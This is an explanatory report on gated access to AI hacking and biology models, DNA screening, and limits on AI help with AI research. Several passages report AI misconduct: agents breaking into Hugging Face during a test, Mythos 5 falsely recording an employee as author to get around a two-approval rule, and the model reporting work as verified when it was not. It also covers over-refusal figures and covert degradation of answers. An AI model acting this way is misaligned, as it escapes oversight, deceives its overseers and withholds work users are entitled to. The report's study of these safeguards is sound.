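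In August OpenAI set up two levels of access within Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models, which at the time included GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate checks that screen hacking requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends this level for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for hacking, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

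Daybreak Blue is still restrictive, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, the Daybreak Blue version with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, as Anthropic did with its own. Daybreak Blue might also comply much more often with requests for the ordinary defensive work it is meant for.

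GPT-5.6-Cyber was also the first of these variants that OpenAI trained to hack better as well as to refuse less. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse result to reports that were sometimes too short. On a harder exploit test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best under the standard limit on the number of steps.

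The next version, GPT-6 Cyber, had a clearer advantage. OpenAI introduced it in November and claims that it outperforms the general model GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks, including those that Astra didn't refuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). On another test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all.

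Training a separate model gives OpenAI some extra protection, because someone who got past every safeguard on Astra would still not have GPT-6 Cyber. Doing the same to Fable 5.2 would give them the hacking ability of Mythos 5.2. But the benefit is limited, because OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking.

### How OpenAI released a model rated "Critical"

Astra was the first model to receive that rating. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

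OpenAI announced the rating and described its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from known flaws, but the company worried that the model had already seen some of the material. It therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

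The rating delayed the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's policy allows it to release a "Critical" model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and the company judged that Astra's did. It had trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, and in its tests Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses further checks in case those refusals fail, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so the model's behaviour varies even among members of the public.

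Besides misuse, OpenAI had to address the danger of its models acting without authorisation. In July its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and strengthened the barriers around it. For the release, it added monitoring that can stop Astra when the model seems to be doing something its user has not authorised. A restricted tier needs this protection as much as a public model does, because the model could cause harm by attacking a system outside the agreed test, even when its user is an honest penetration tester. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking such systems 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

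OpenAI then planned to release Astra's abilities in stages. The public would get the model with its most advanced hacking abilities blocked. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by defenders in Daybreak Blue. The company acknowledged that the restrictions would stop some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports.

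The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel Daybreak Blue's limits still put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is plausible for building exploits, because Daybreak Blue refuses much of that work. GPT-6 Cyber would do it, but OpenAI at first offered that model only to selected Daybreak Red customers.

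### Google's Fairwind Program

In July, Google announced a limited pilot that would offer a hacking model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). In September, it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer version, 3.8 Flash Cyber. The program has more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority.

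Google's model belongs to its cheaper Flash line and works with CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws, then writes and checks repairs. The programme therefore focuses more on repair than Daybreak Red does, although its rules also allow authorised simulated attacks. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it. Other Google Cloud customers can still run CodeMender with public models.

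### A small penetration-testing firm applies

Suppose a firm with six employees tests the websites of clinics and local shops. One client's site uses React, the website toolkit with the critical flaw described earlier. The client has fixed the flaw on its site and wants proof that the fix works. The firm asks a public Claude model to write an exploit and run it against the site, but a classifier blocks the request.

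The firm needs Red Team Access, because Defense Access does not cover penetration tests. It pays for Anthropic's Team plan, which is limited to Defense Access, so it first has to open an Enterprise or developer account. An administrator of that account then applies. Anthropic asks for the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and may ask the administrator for a photo of an identity document and a live selfie.

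An established testing firm can qualify with a single proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. This firm has neither, so it must meet four other requirements:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
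- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. The firm must also attest to the security controls for its level, including background checks and devices that it controls. Meeting these requirements could be a larger burden than the paperwork if the firm's testers are used to working on their own laptops.

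Reviews are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. The firm can use Defense Access while it waits, if it qualifies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm must also register its testing as a managed service. It has to explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer must sign off. This second review takes about a week. The firm's staff must review everything they deliver, and clients may not prompt the model or see its raw answers. Serving clients without registering breaks the rules and can lead to removal from the programme.

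After about three weeks, if both reviews meet their targets, an administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the testers and turns off access keys. The testers can then build the exploit and run it against the client's site, provided the client has authorised the test. The evidence in the application covers only the firm's identity and past work, so it cannot prove that a future client has given permission. Anthropic has to rely on the firm's honesty and on its own monitoring for that. A dishonest firm that met the requirements could gain access, but its name and registration would already be on record.

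OpenAI would let one of the testers apply for Daybreak Red as an individual, whereas Anthropic gives Red Team Access only to organisations. OpenAI has also let companies such as Accenture and IBM use its hacking models in client work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Google's programme looks less suitable for a firm this small because it prioritises governments and essential services.

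If the firm later won a contract to test a power station's safety systems, Red Team Access would no longer be enough, and the firm would have to apply for Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews each of those applications with the American government.

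## How is access to dangerous biological design restricted?

Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes for biologists much like those they run for security testers, but these cover only part of the AI that someone could misuse in biology. Biological design tools such as Evo 2 come from many separate groups, and many of these tools are small academic models that anyone can download.

AI tools can already design working viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these phages proved viable in the laboratory. Nobody has yet published an experimentally confirmed new human pathogen designed by AI. Such a pathogen would need several traits together, such as the ability to spread and to evade immunity, and a new sequence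 may have none of them.

General-purpose models can now do some of this design work too. Claude, for example, has designed new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked.

### Which biology requests Fable passes on

Anthropic's public Fable models route many biology requests to a weaker model, Opus 5, and the user sees a notice about the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the rerouted requests include a large share of those in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. The company therefore doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development.

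The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a student who attaches a virology paper to a harmless question could trigger the switch. Opus 5 has safeguards too, and if they also block the request, the user can only reword it and try again. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests even when it blocks them before the model has written anything. Its classifiers make more mistakes on hacking requests, and it doesn't charge for the ones it blocks at that stage.

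Anthropic considers medicine and biology AI's greatest opportunity, but it blocks drug design because harmful work can look like legitimate research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of legitimate research that involves dangerous steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to pass off harmful work as research like this.

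Chan and colleagues describe a more direct example from chemistry. Researchers took a model built for drug discovery and within hours had it list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. These were only computer predictions, but they show how easily someone can misuse a tool for making medicines.

Anthropic blocks biology requests broadly because it thinks a single misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so the company launched it with almost all biology blocked. Fable now answers many more everyday questions about health and school biology, but dual-use research requests still go to Opus.

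This fallback protects the public only if the fallback model is less capable or its own safeguards hold. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5, which is older than Opus 5.5, so these scores don't measure the fallback directly. They do suggest that as Opus models improve, passing requests to them will protect the public less, and protection will depend more on the safeguards on Opus.

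### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Biologists waited longer than security testers for a way past these blocks. In late August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. The company was setting up an access programme with the American government and had enrolled its first participants. In September, it promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* that enrolment for scientists would open soon.

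Researchers can now apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives life science professionals access to Mythos (including Mythos 5.2), Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic calls more permissive for biology. "More permissive" implies that some requests remain blocked even for vetted users.

Anthropic stores data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, which could deter a drug company with secret compounds from using them. Anthropic states an exemption from this storage only for the hacking programme, so drug companies may have to accept it for now.

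### GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's second programme

OpenAI has trained a separate model, GPT‑Rosalind, for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it can review evidence, plan experiments and operate scientific software. OpenAI launched it in April for selected business customers in the United States, working with companies such as Amgen and Moderna, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

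OpenAI also offers vetted organisations its general models for biology under a second programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research. Both programmes vet the institution as well as the person who applies.

Suppose a university laboratory developing a vaccine wants GPT-Rosalind. The application form for the model's research preview, OpenAI's *Request access*, shows what the company looks for. The person who submits the form has to pass a government identity check and give basic information about the organisation. The research must be legitimate and have a clear public benefit. The university also has to show that it has:

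- a way to report misconduct
- controls against misuse by its own staff
- a named person responsible for safety and oversight
- secure accounts, open only to people with an approved need

If the laboratory only needs the general models, it can apply for the second programme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires that the research fit the institution's mission. OpenAI may approve uses such as vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. A member that suspects misuse or unauthorised access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most members must cover certain third-party claims if someone uses their login details in breach of the terms, so a university has a financial reason to monitor its researchers.

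OpenAI's focus on institutions makes sense in biology because a well-run laboratory already has people who oversee dangerous work. But it leaves independent biologists with no obvious way to get access, whereas individual security testers can apply for Daybreak Red. Small companies have an easier route than before because OpenAI now provides a managed workspace for qualified organisations that lack a business account. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

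The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested the April version of GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating one. Taking the best of ten overstates the model's typical performance, though a laboratory that can test several candidates might work the same way.

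GPT-Rosalind's lead over OpenAI's general models was small, however. In OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, an updated version scored 27.5% against GPT-5.5's 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, and 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics. The gap was wider on questions about real laboratory protocols, at 63.2% against 55.8%. Both models may have improved since, and the tests measured skill at useful research, which may be a poor guide to dangerous ability. Still, if a general model comes this close, restricting Rosalind alone keeps little from the public, and most of the protection has to come from the safeguards on the general models.

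### Tools that cannot refuse

Safeguards that rely on a model refusing requests barely apply to biological design tools. A general model can refuse because it receives requests in ordinary language, whereas a design tool receives a sequence or structure and predicts or completes it. Chan and colleagues explain that these tools cannot infer a user's intent, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

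The number of tools makes access hard to restrict. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and found that 47 (82.5%) had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open.

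The first percentage overstates how much is freely available, because a tool can have one open component and still keep its weights private. The second may describe only a handful of tools, since eight out of 13 would give the same figure. The analysts also found no correlation between a tool's dangerous abilities and how easy it was to get. This is more troubling, because it suggests that developers of the riskier tools were no more careful about releasing them.

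Chan and colleagues judge an ability's danger by what harmful use it could serve, how easily people can get it, and how serious the consequences could be. Their high-risk group includes AI that runs laboratory experiments by itself and tools that could help a design escape DNA screening. They rate most data analysis as low risk and protein design alone as moderate, though the risk rises if the user can also have DNA made. They call these groups a rough guide for policy, not a validated score. The earlier analysis made its own judgements, so its "potentially dangerous" tools may not match the high-risk group.

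### Managed access and control of data

Managed access applies the idea of structured access to biological design tools. Developers vet people before giving them a powerful tool, then monitor how they use it.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a three-tier scheme for biology, adapted from rules against money laundering. Under those rules, banks check a customer's identity when the account opens, then look for suspicious patterns in the payments. The scheme's first tier verifies a researcher's identity and makes an institution accountable for them. The other two tiers screen what the tool produces and look for suspicious patterns of use over time. Monitoring could detect requests that became dangerous gradually, which identity checks alone would miss, but the identity checks are needed to establish who made them.

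This scheme resembles Wybitul's credentials but places more emphasis on how users behave after approval. It would rely on universities and research institutes because they already vet people through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. That would help small academic groups, which may lack the staff and money to check users themselves. But the scheme protects poorly against a trusted researcher who decides to do harm. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate danger because insiders can get around verification and monitoring. Institutions also differ in how well they supervise their staff, so approval from one might mean less than approval from another.

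Checking the protein sequences a model writes is important even for general models. Chan and colleagues report a test in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its sequences were. A system that checked only the wording of requests could therefore miss dangerous results and block harmless ones.

Developers can also control the data used to train a design tool. Chan and colleagues recommend checking where the data come from, rating their risk and leaving out the most sensitive, such as some pathogen sequences. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. But someone who has the model's weights and the missing data can train it further and partly restore the lost ability.

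The exclusion would work better if that person couldn't get the data either. Database operators could reserve the most hazardous new data for vetted researchers, as a developer does with a restricted model, but they couldn't recall sequences that people have already copied. Restriction would also hinder medical research, since researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up vaccine development. A narrow rule for new, especially dangerous data seems more workable than trying to hide pathogen biology in general.

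### When the tool is already public

Managed access can do very little about a tool whose weights are already public, because its developer can no longer screen results or withdraw access. Weight locking offers partial protection by changing a model's weights before release so that further training is less effective at restoring forbidden abilities. It can't protect tools that people have already downloaded. Researchers who knew how the lock worked still recovered some of those abilities, so Chan and colleagues regard it as a supplement.

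Restricting new tools could still be worthwhile if they turn out to be much more capable than today's. The benefit would depend on many countries taking part, because a researcher who can't use an American tool may find a similar one elsewhere. It would also depend on academics accepting limits on the open publication that lets others check and build on their work.

Safeguards on general models have some value even when design tools are public, because a general model could otherwise help a novice choose a tool and interpret its results. An expert doesn't need that help, and a determined novice might get it from an open-weight general model. Restrictions on AI therefore fall well short of preventing access to dangerous biological design, and the danger depends heavily on how hard it is to turn a design into a working organism.

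### What AI adds in the laboratory

Early experiments suggested that AI helped little even with planning. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating biological threats and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. RAND, a research institute, had teams plan attacks with and without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Neither study involved laboratory work, and today's models are far more capable.

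The most direct evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that represent parts of the process for making a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others worked without them. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, which is four people and five people if the groups were about the same size.

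The result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished that even a doubling of that number might have been indistinguishable from chance. Chan and colleagues note that participants with AI made modest gains on intermediate steps. The trial covered only novices, and people with basic university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer.

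Newer studies show much larger gains on computer-based tasks than that trial showed in the laboratory. In a 2026 study with eight sets of these tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices who had only the internet. In another test, virologists correctly answered 22.1% of troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, while the best model answered 43.8%. Chan and colleagues warn that such scores may not predict success in the laboratory, where a person has to carry out each step and notice when something has gone wrong.

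According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, practical skill is a smaller obstacle than others claim, and current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Accurate guidance is weaker evidence than a novice's success, but it is a good reason to repeat the trial with newer models, which no published study seems to have done yet.

Anthropic's decision to block drug design depends less on the risk from novices than this debate suggests. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious actor. It cited an American intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A trial of novices doesn't measure how much a model would help people who already have a laboratory and years of training.

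Outsiders have little evidence to check Anthropic's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, objects that the company disclosed no independent evaluation of chemical and biological risk, although it gave outside reviewers a near-final model to assess several other risks. In September, Anthropic said it had found cases where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons, but some people were sceptical, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Anthropic loses biology customers by blocking their work, which is some reason to believe that it takes the danger seriously, but this does not replace an outside test.

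### Screening orders for DNA

Biological misuse can still be stopped after a model has produced a dangerous design, because someone must then obtain the DNA and get it to work in living cells. This takes materials, equipment and practice, and experiments often fail. A hacker, by contrast, can run an exploit as soon as a model has written it. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters in September that the final test in biology would remain laboratory work for a while, according to Business Standard.

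Many researchers order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with a database of known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever AI the customer used, so they can catch a design made with an open tool that no AI developer controls. SecureDNA, a screening system, makes the comparison without revealing the customer's sequence or the contents of the database.

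Screening has relied mainly on similarity to known hazards, which is a weakness because AI can design proteins that work like a known one but have quite different sequences. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which existing systems did not reliably detect such variants of dangerous proteins. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised systems did much better. Chan and colleagues want screening to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. This is harder because a company has to predict the function of a sequence nobody has seen before.

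Companies also differ in how they screen, and each normally sees only its own orders. A careful company spends more time on screening and may lose business to a careless one, and a customer it turns away can order elsewhere. Chan and colleagues suggest common definitions of dangerous sequences and a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers.

Automation could gradually weaken the physical barrier too. In three laboratory experiments, a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions from an OpenAI model. Assembling DNA is one step in a long process, and Kauderer-Abrams described AI's automation of laboratory work as at a very early stage. A robot still needs DNA to work with, so screening would remain useful even if AI took over more of the manual work.

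Benchtop synthesisers are a more immediate problem because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without sending the full sequence to an outside company. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening, user checks and regular updates into these machines. The screening would also have to resist tampering, because the machine's owner might be the person trying to make dangerous DNA.

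## Can help with AI research be restricted?

A restriction on help with AI research has to apply at the model itself, because there is no later checkpoint like the screening of DNA orders. A developer can run better training code as soon as a model has written it. The one large trial of such a restriction began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. It promised to tell users whenever one of these passed their request to Opus 4.8. The post did not mention that Fable 5 would also give weaker help, without telling them, to people who seemed to be developing frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. Anthropic disclosed this restriction on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

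*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of that passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and runs the first stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads one training run over many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's request, by adding signals inside the network that push its output in a chosen direction, or by fine-tuning a small part of the model. It expected to affect about 0.03% of requests, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

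Anthropic had given its main reason in a February report on the risks of its models. It feared that it was helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms do little to stop companies willing to break them. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic later clarified that its primary target was foreign adversaries.

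In the February report, Anthropic was less certain than the June policy suggests, writing that faster AI development might raise or lower the overall risk. Faster development leaves less time to study each generation of models and to write regulation, but it could also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. Preserving that lead is a reason to deny help to Chinese developers, but not to American ones.

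Anthropic hid the limits because a visible block shows users which requests trigger it, so they can reword a request until it gets through. A visible block has to stop a wider range of requests to prevent this, and so will affect more innocent users. Anthropic thought a hidden block could be narrow and still work.

### Protest and reversal

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible blocks on hacking and biology, but asked why it hadn't built a classifier for AI research too. The different treatment made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position. He also considered any model misaligned with its user if it becomes less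 intelligent without notice.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the secrecy would damage the broader case for AI safety by lending support to people who say that developers exaggerate dangers to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard, whose case against restriction came up earlier, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

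Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that involves building AI models. Anthropic's launch post describes such work in biology, in which Mythos 5 designed and trained a model that identifies cells with the same role in distantly related animals, using data from 138 species. The hidden limits were aimed at much larger language models and may never have affected projects like this, but a biologist had no way to check.

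Safety researchers had a similar problem, because studying and testing models uses much of the same code as building them. Some hesitated to use Fable at all, since they couldn't tell whether their work counted as frontier development. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that the limits would stop academics from measuring the model's abilities. A poor result might have meant that Fable was bad at the task or that Anthropic's limits had made it perform badly. Mistaken blocks would also have been hard to correct, because users can't report a block they don't know about.

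Anthropic changed the policy on the evening of 10 June, a day after the launch, apologising and saying it had made the wrong trade-off. From then on, Fable would visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and software that called the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned that users would see more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

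In thezvi's view, Anthropic was right to keep rivals from using its best model but should have done so openly. The post argues that even ten times as many visible blocks would do less harm than a hidden limit, because a hidden limit makes far more people suspicious than it affects. This seems right, especially for researchers, who may build months of work on a single result.

### What Fable blocks now

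In October, Anthropic described the blocked work as a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels (low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations) for certain non-standard chips. The extra false alarms may not have lasted, since Anthropic says this classifier was among those with the lowest false alarm rates as of September. No outsider seems to have checked this claim.

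A test in the Anthropic system card shows roughly how much less the fallback model can help. Each model had to speed up the training of a small language model. On average, Mythos 5 made it about 70 times as fast, and Opus 4.8, the fallback, about 33 times. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, so even the fallback gives substantial help.

Opus 4.8 also did worse than it could have, because it usually stopped after one round of improvements. Opus 4.7, an older public model, reached 51 times. A rival could probably recover part of the difference by telling Opus 4.8 to keep going. The gap may be wider in real frontier development, where a training run occupies thousands of chips, but on this evidence the block slows a rival without stopping it.

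### Why AI research is harder to restrict than hacking or biology

Most of the help a model gives AI developers is ordinary software engineering. Anthropic published several sessions to show how its staff typically used Mythos 5. In one, a researcher had it build and run an experiment on steering a model's behaviour. In another, an engineer had it translate a set of safety-test questions into six languages and fix a broken login key along the way. In a third, the model added an optional setting to a programming tool. A classifier can recognise chip design, but Anthropic could not block everyday work like this without blocking programming.

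No single answer to an AI research question is harmful, either. A working exploit can do damage by itself, whereas faster training code is dangerous only as one of thousands of contributions to a model that someone later misuses or loses control of. This makes it less serious when a safeguard misses a request. A rival developer needs steady help for months, so a safeguard that caught most requests would still slow it down, while someone making a pathogen might need to get past the safeguard only once. But it also leaves the company running the safeguard without a clear standard for what to block, because nobody can identify which answer made AI progress too fast.

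Anthropic's motives are also harder to judge, because blocking frontier AI development holds back its competitors, while blocking biology loses it customers. thezvi suspects a mixture of commercial and safety motives and considers both legitimate, but outsiders can't treat this block as a sign of sincere concern and have more reason to ask for independent evidence. The stated purpose is to avoid helping developers with weaker safeguards, but the block applies to developers regardless of their safeguards.

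Vetting could help outside researchers, as it does in the other domains. The June launch post described vetted access for hacking and biology but not for AI research. Anthropic could check whether an applicant works for a university, a testing organisation or a competitor more easily than it can check a penetration tester's intentions. But competitors employ safety researchers too, and an academic who obtained better training code could later publish it or take it to a new employer.

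### The developer's own staff as the restricted tier

Employees of the company that made a model have the fullest access to its skill at AI research, and they get it first. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that Fable 5 was released to the public more than two months after its training ended, but bases this on the earlier Mythos release and calls the measure imperfect. In effect, internal use is the restricted tier for AI research, and employees don't have to apply to an outside body to join it.

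The company that benefits from this tier also supervises it. Anthropic uses automated checks to monitor its employees' use of new models, and through them it found that Mythos 5 sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. In one session, an employee wanted to merge code that needed two approvals because an AI had written it. The model tried to record the employee as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it. Vetting the user would not have prevented the attempt, since the employee hadn't asked for the deception.

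### How much faster AI has made AI research

Internal use matters most if it speeds up development of the next model. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work Claude leads doesn't show how much faster research has become. If that 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest of the work, so the true figure could be higher.

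In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the system saves less time than the length of the tasks suggests.

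Anthropic sets a high threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met neither condition. The company's internal measures showed a real speed-up, but it was "well short" of a doubling, and the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in judging what to research.

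Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model for evidence that it could not replace the company's researchers. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. Once, while monitoring a software release, it declared everything healthy after checking for only one kind of error, and it later undercounted the failures by a factor of 20. These are serious mistakes for a researcher to make, but they are rare enough that a supervised model could still save a great deal of time.

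METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its ability. Thezvi calls full and reliable automation of such projects a very demanding standard. Thezvi also notes a tension in Anthropic's position, because the company judged the model far from its threshold but considered the model's help too valuable to give to rivals.

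In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's reviewers, who had seen some unpublished material, wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did not think the company had adequately supported this conclusion. They still held this view in an updated version, which METR (2026) wrote to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

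Anthropic's estimates have also moved closer to its limit. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company described its research as significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated a factor of about 1.9, almost a doubling, for an unreleased model.

### Does a lead in AI research compound?

A better hacking model finds more flaws but does little to help build the next hacking model. A better biology model can suggest experiments whose results help train its successor, but lab work limits the pace. A model that is good at AI research directly helps build a better one, which then helps even more. If this feedback is strong enough, a small lead could grow into a large one. MacAskill's proposal for an international monopoly on training such models is based largely on this expectation.

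When AI models help with AI research, progress accelerates only if they add speed faster than the research gets harder. Suppose progress comes in equal steps, and each step takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each new model also makes research 1.5 times as fast, the two effects cancel and every step takes the same time.

If each step takes *h* times as much work as the one before, and research goes *m* times as fast, the step takes *h*/*m* times as long. In the table, the first step takes 12 months and *h* is 1.5.

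| Gain in research speed per step (*m*) | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a large speed-up at one moment does not prove that progress is compounding. AI could make researchers nearly twice as fast while models kept improving at the old rate, if new advances had become nearly twice as hard to find. Progress compounds only if each generation of models adds more speed than the growing difficulty takes away.

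Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Researchers have to wait for experiments to run, and chips are scarce. If half of their time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, even finishing the other half instantly would only double their overall speed. Anthropic's finding that the gains are mostly in engineering suggests this limit could matter soon, unless models also get better at choosing which experiments to run.

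Even strong feedback would not by itself lengthen a lead measured in time. Suppose a rival is six months behind, with equal resources and its own models to help it. It goes through the same steps at the same speeds, so it reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. The relative lead, meaning how much better the leader's model is at a given moment, does grow. In the bottom row of the table, six months covers half of the first step but more than the whole of the fourth. The relative lead grows in proportion to the pace of progress, so it doubles only if the pace doubles.

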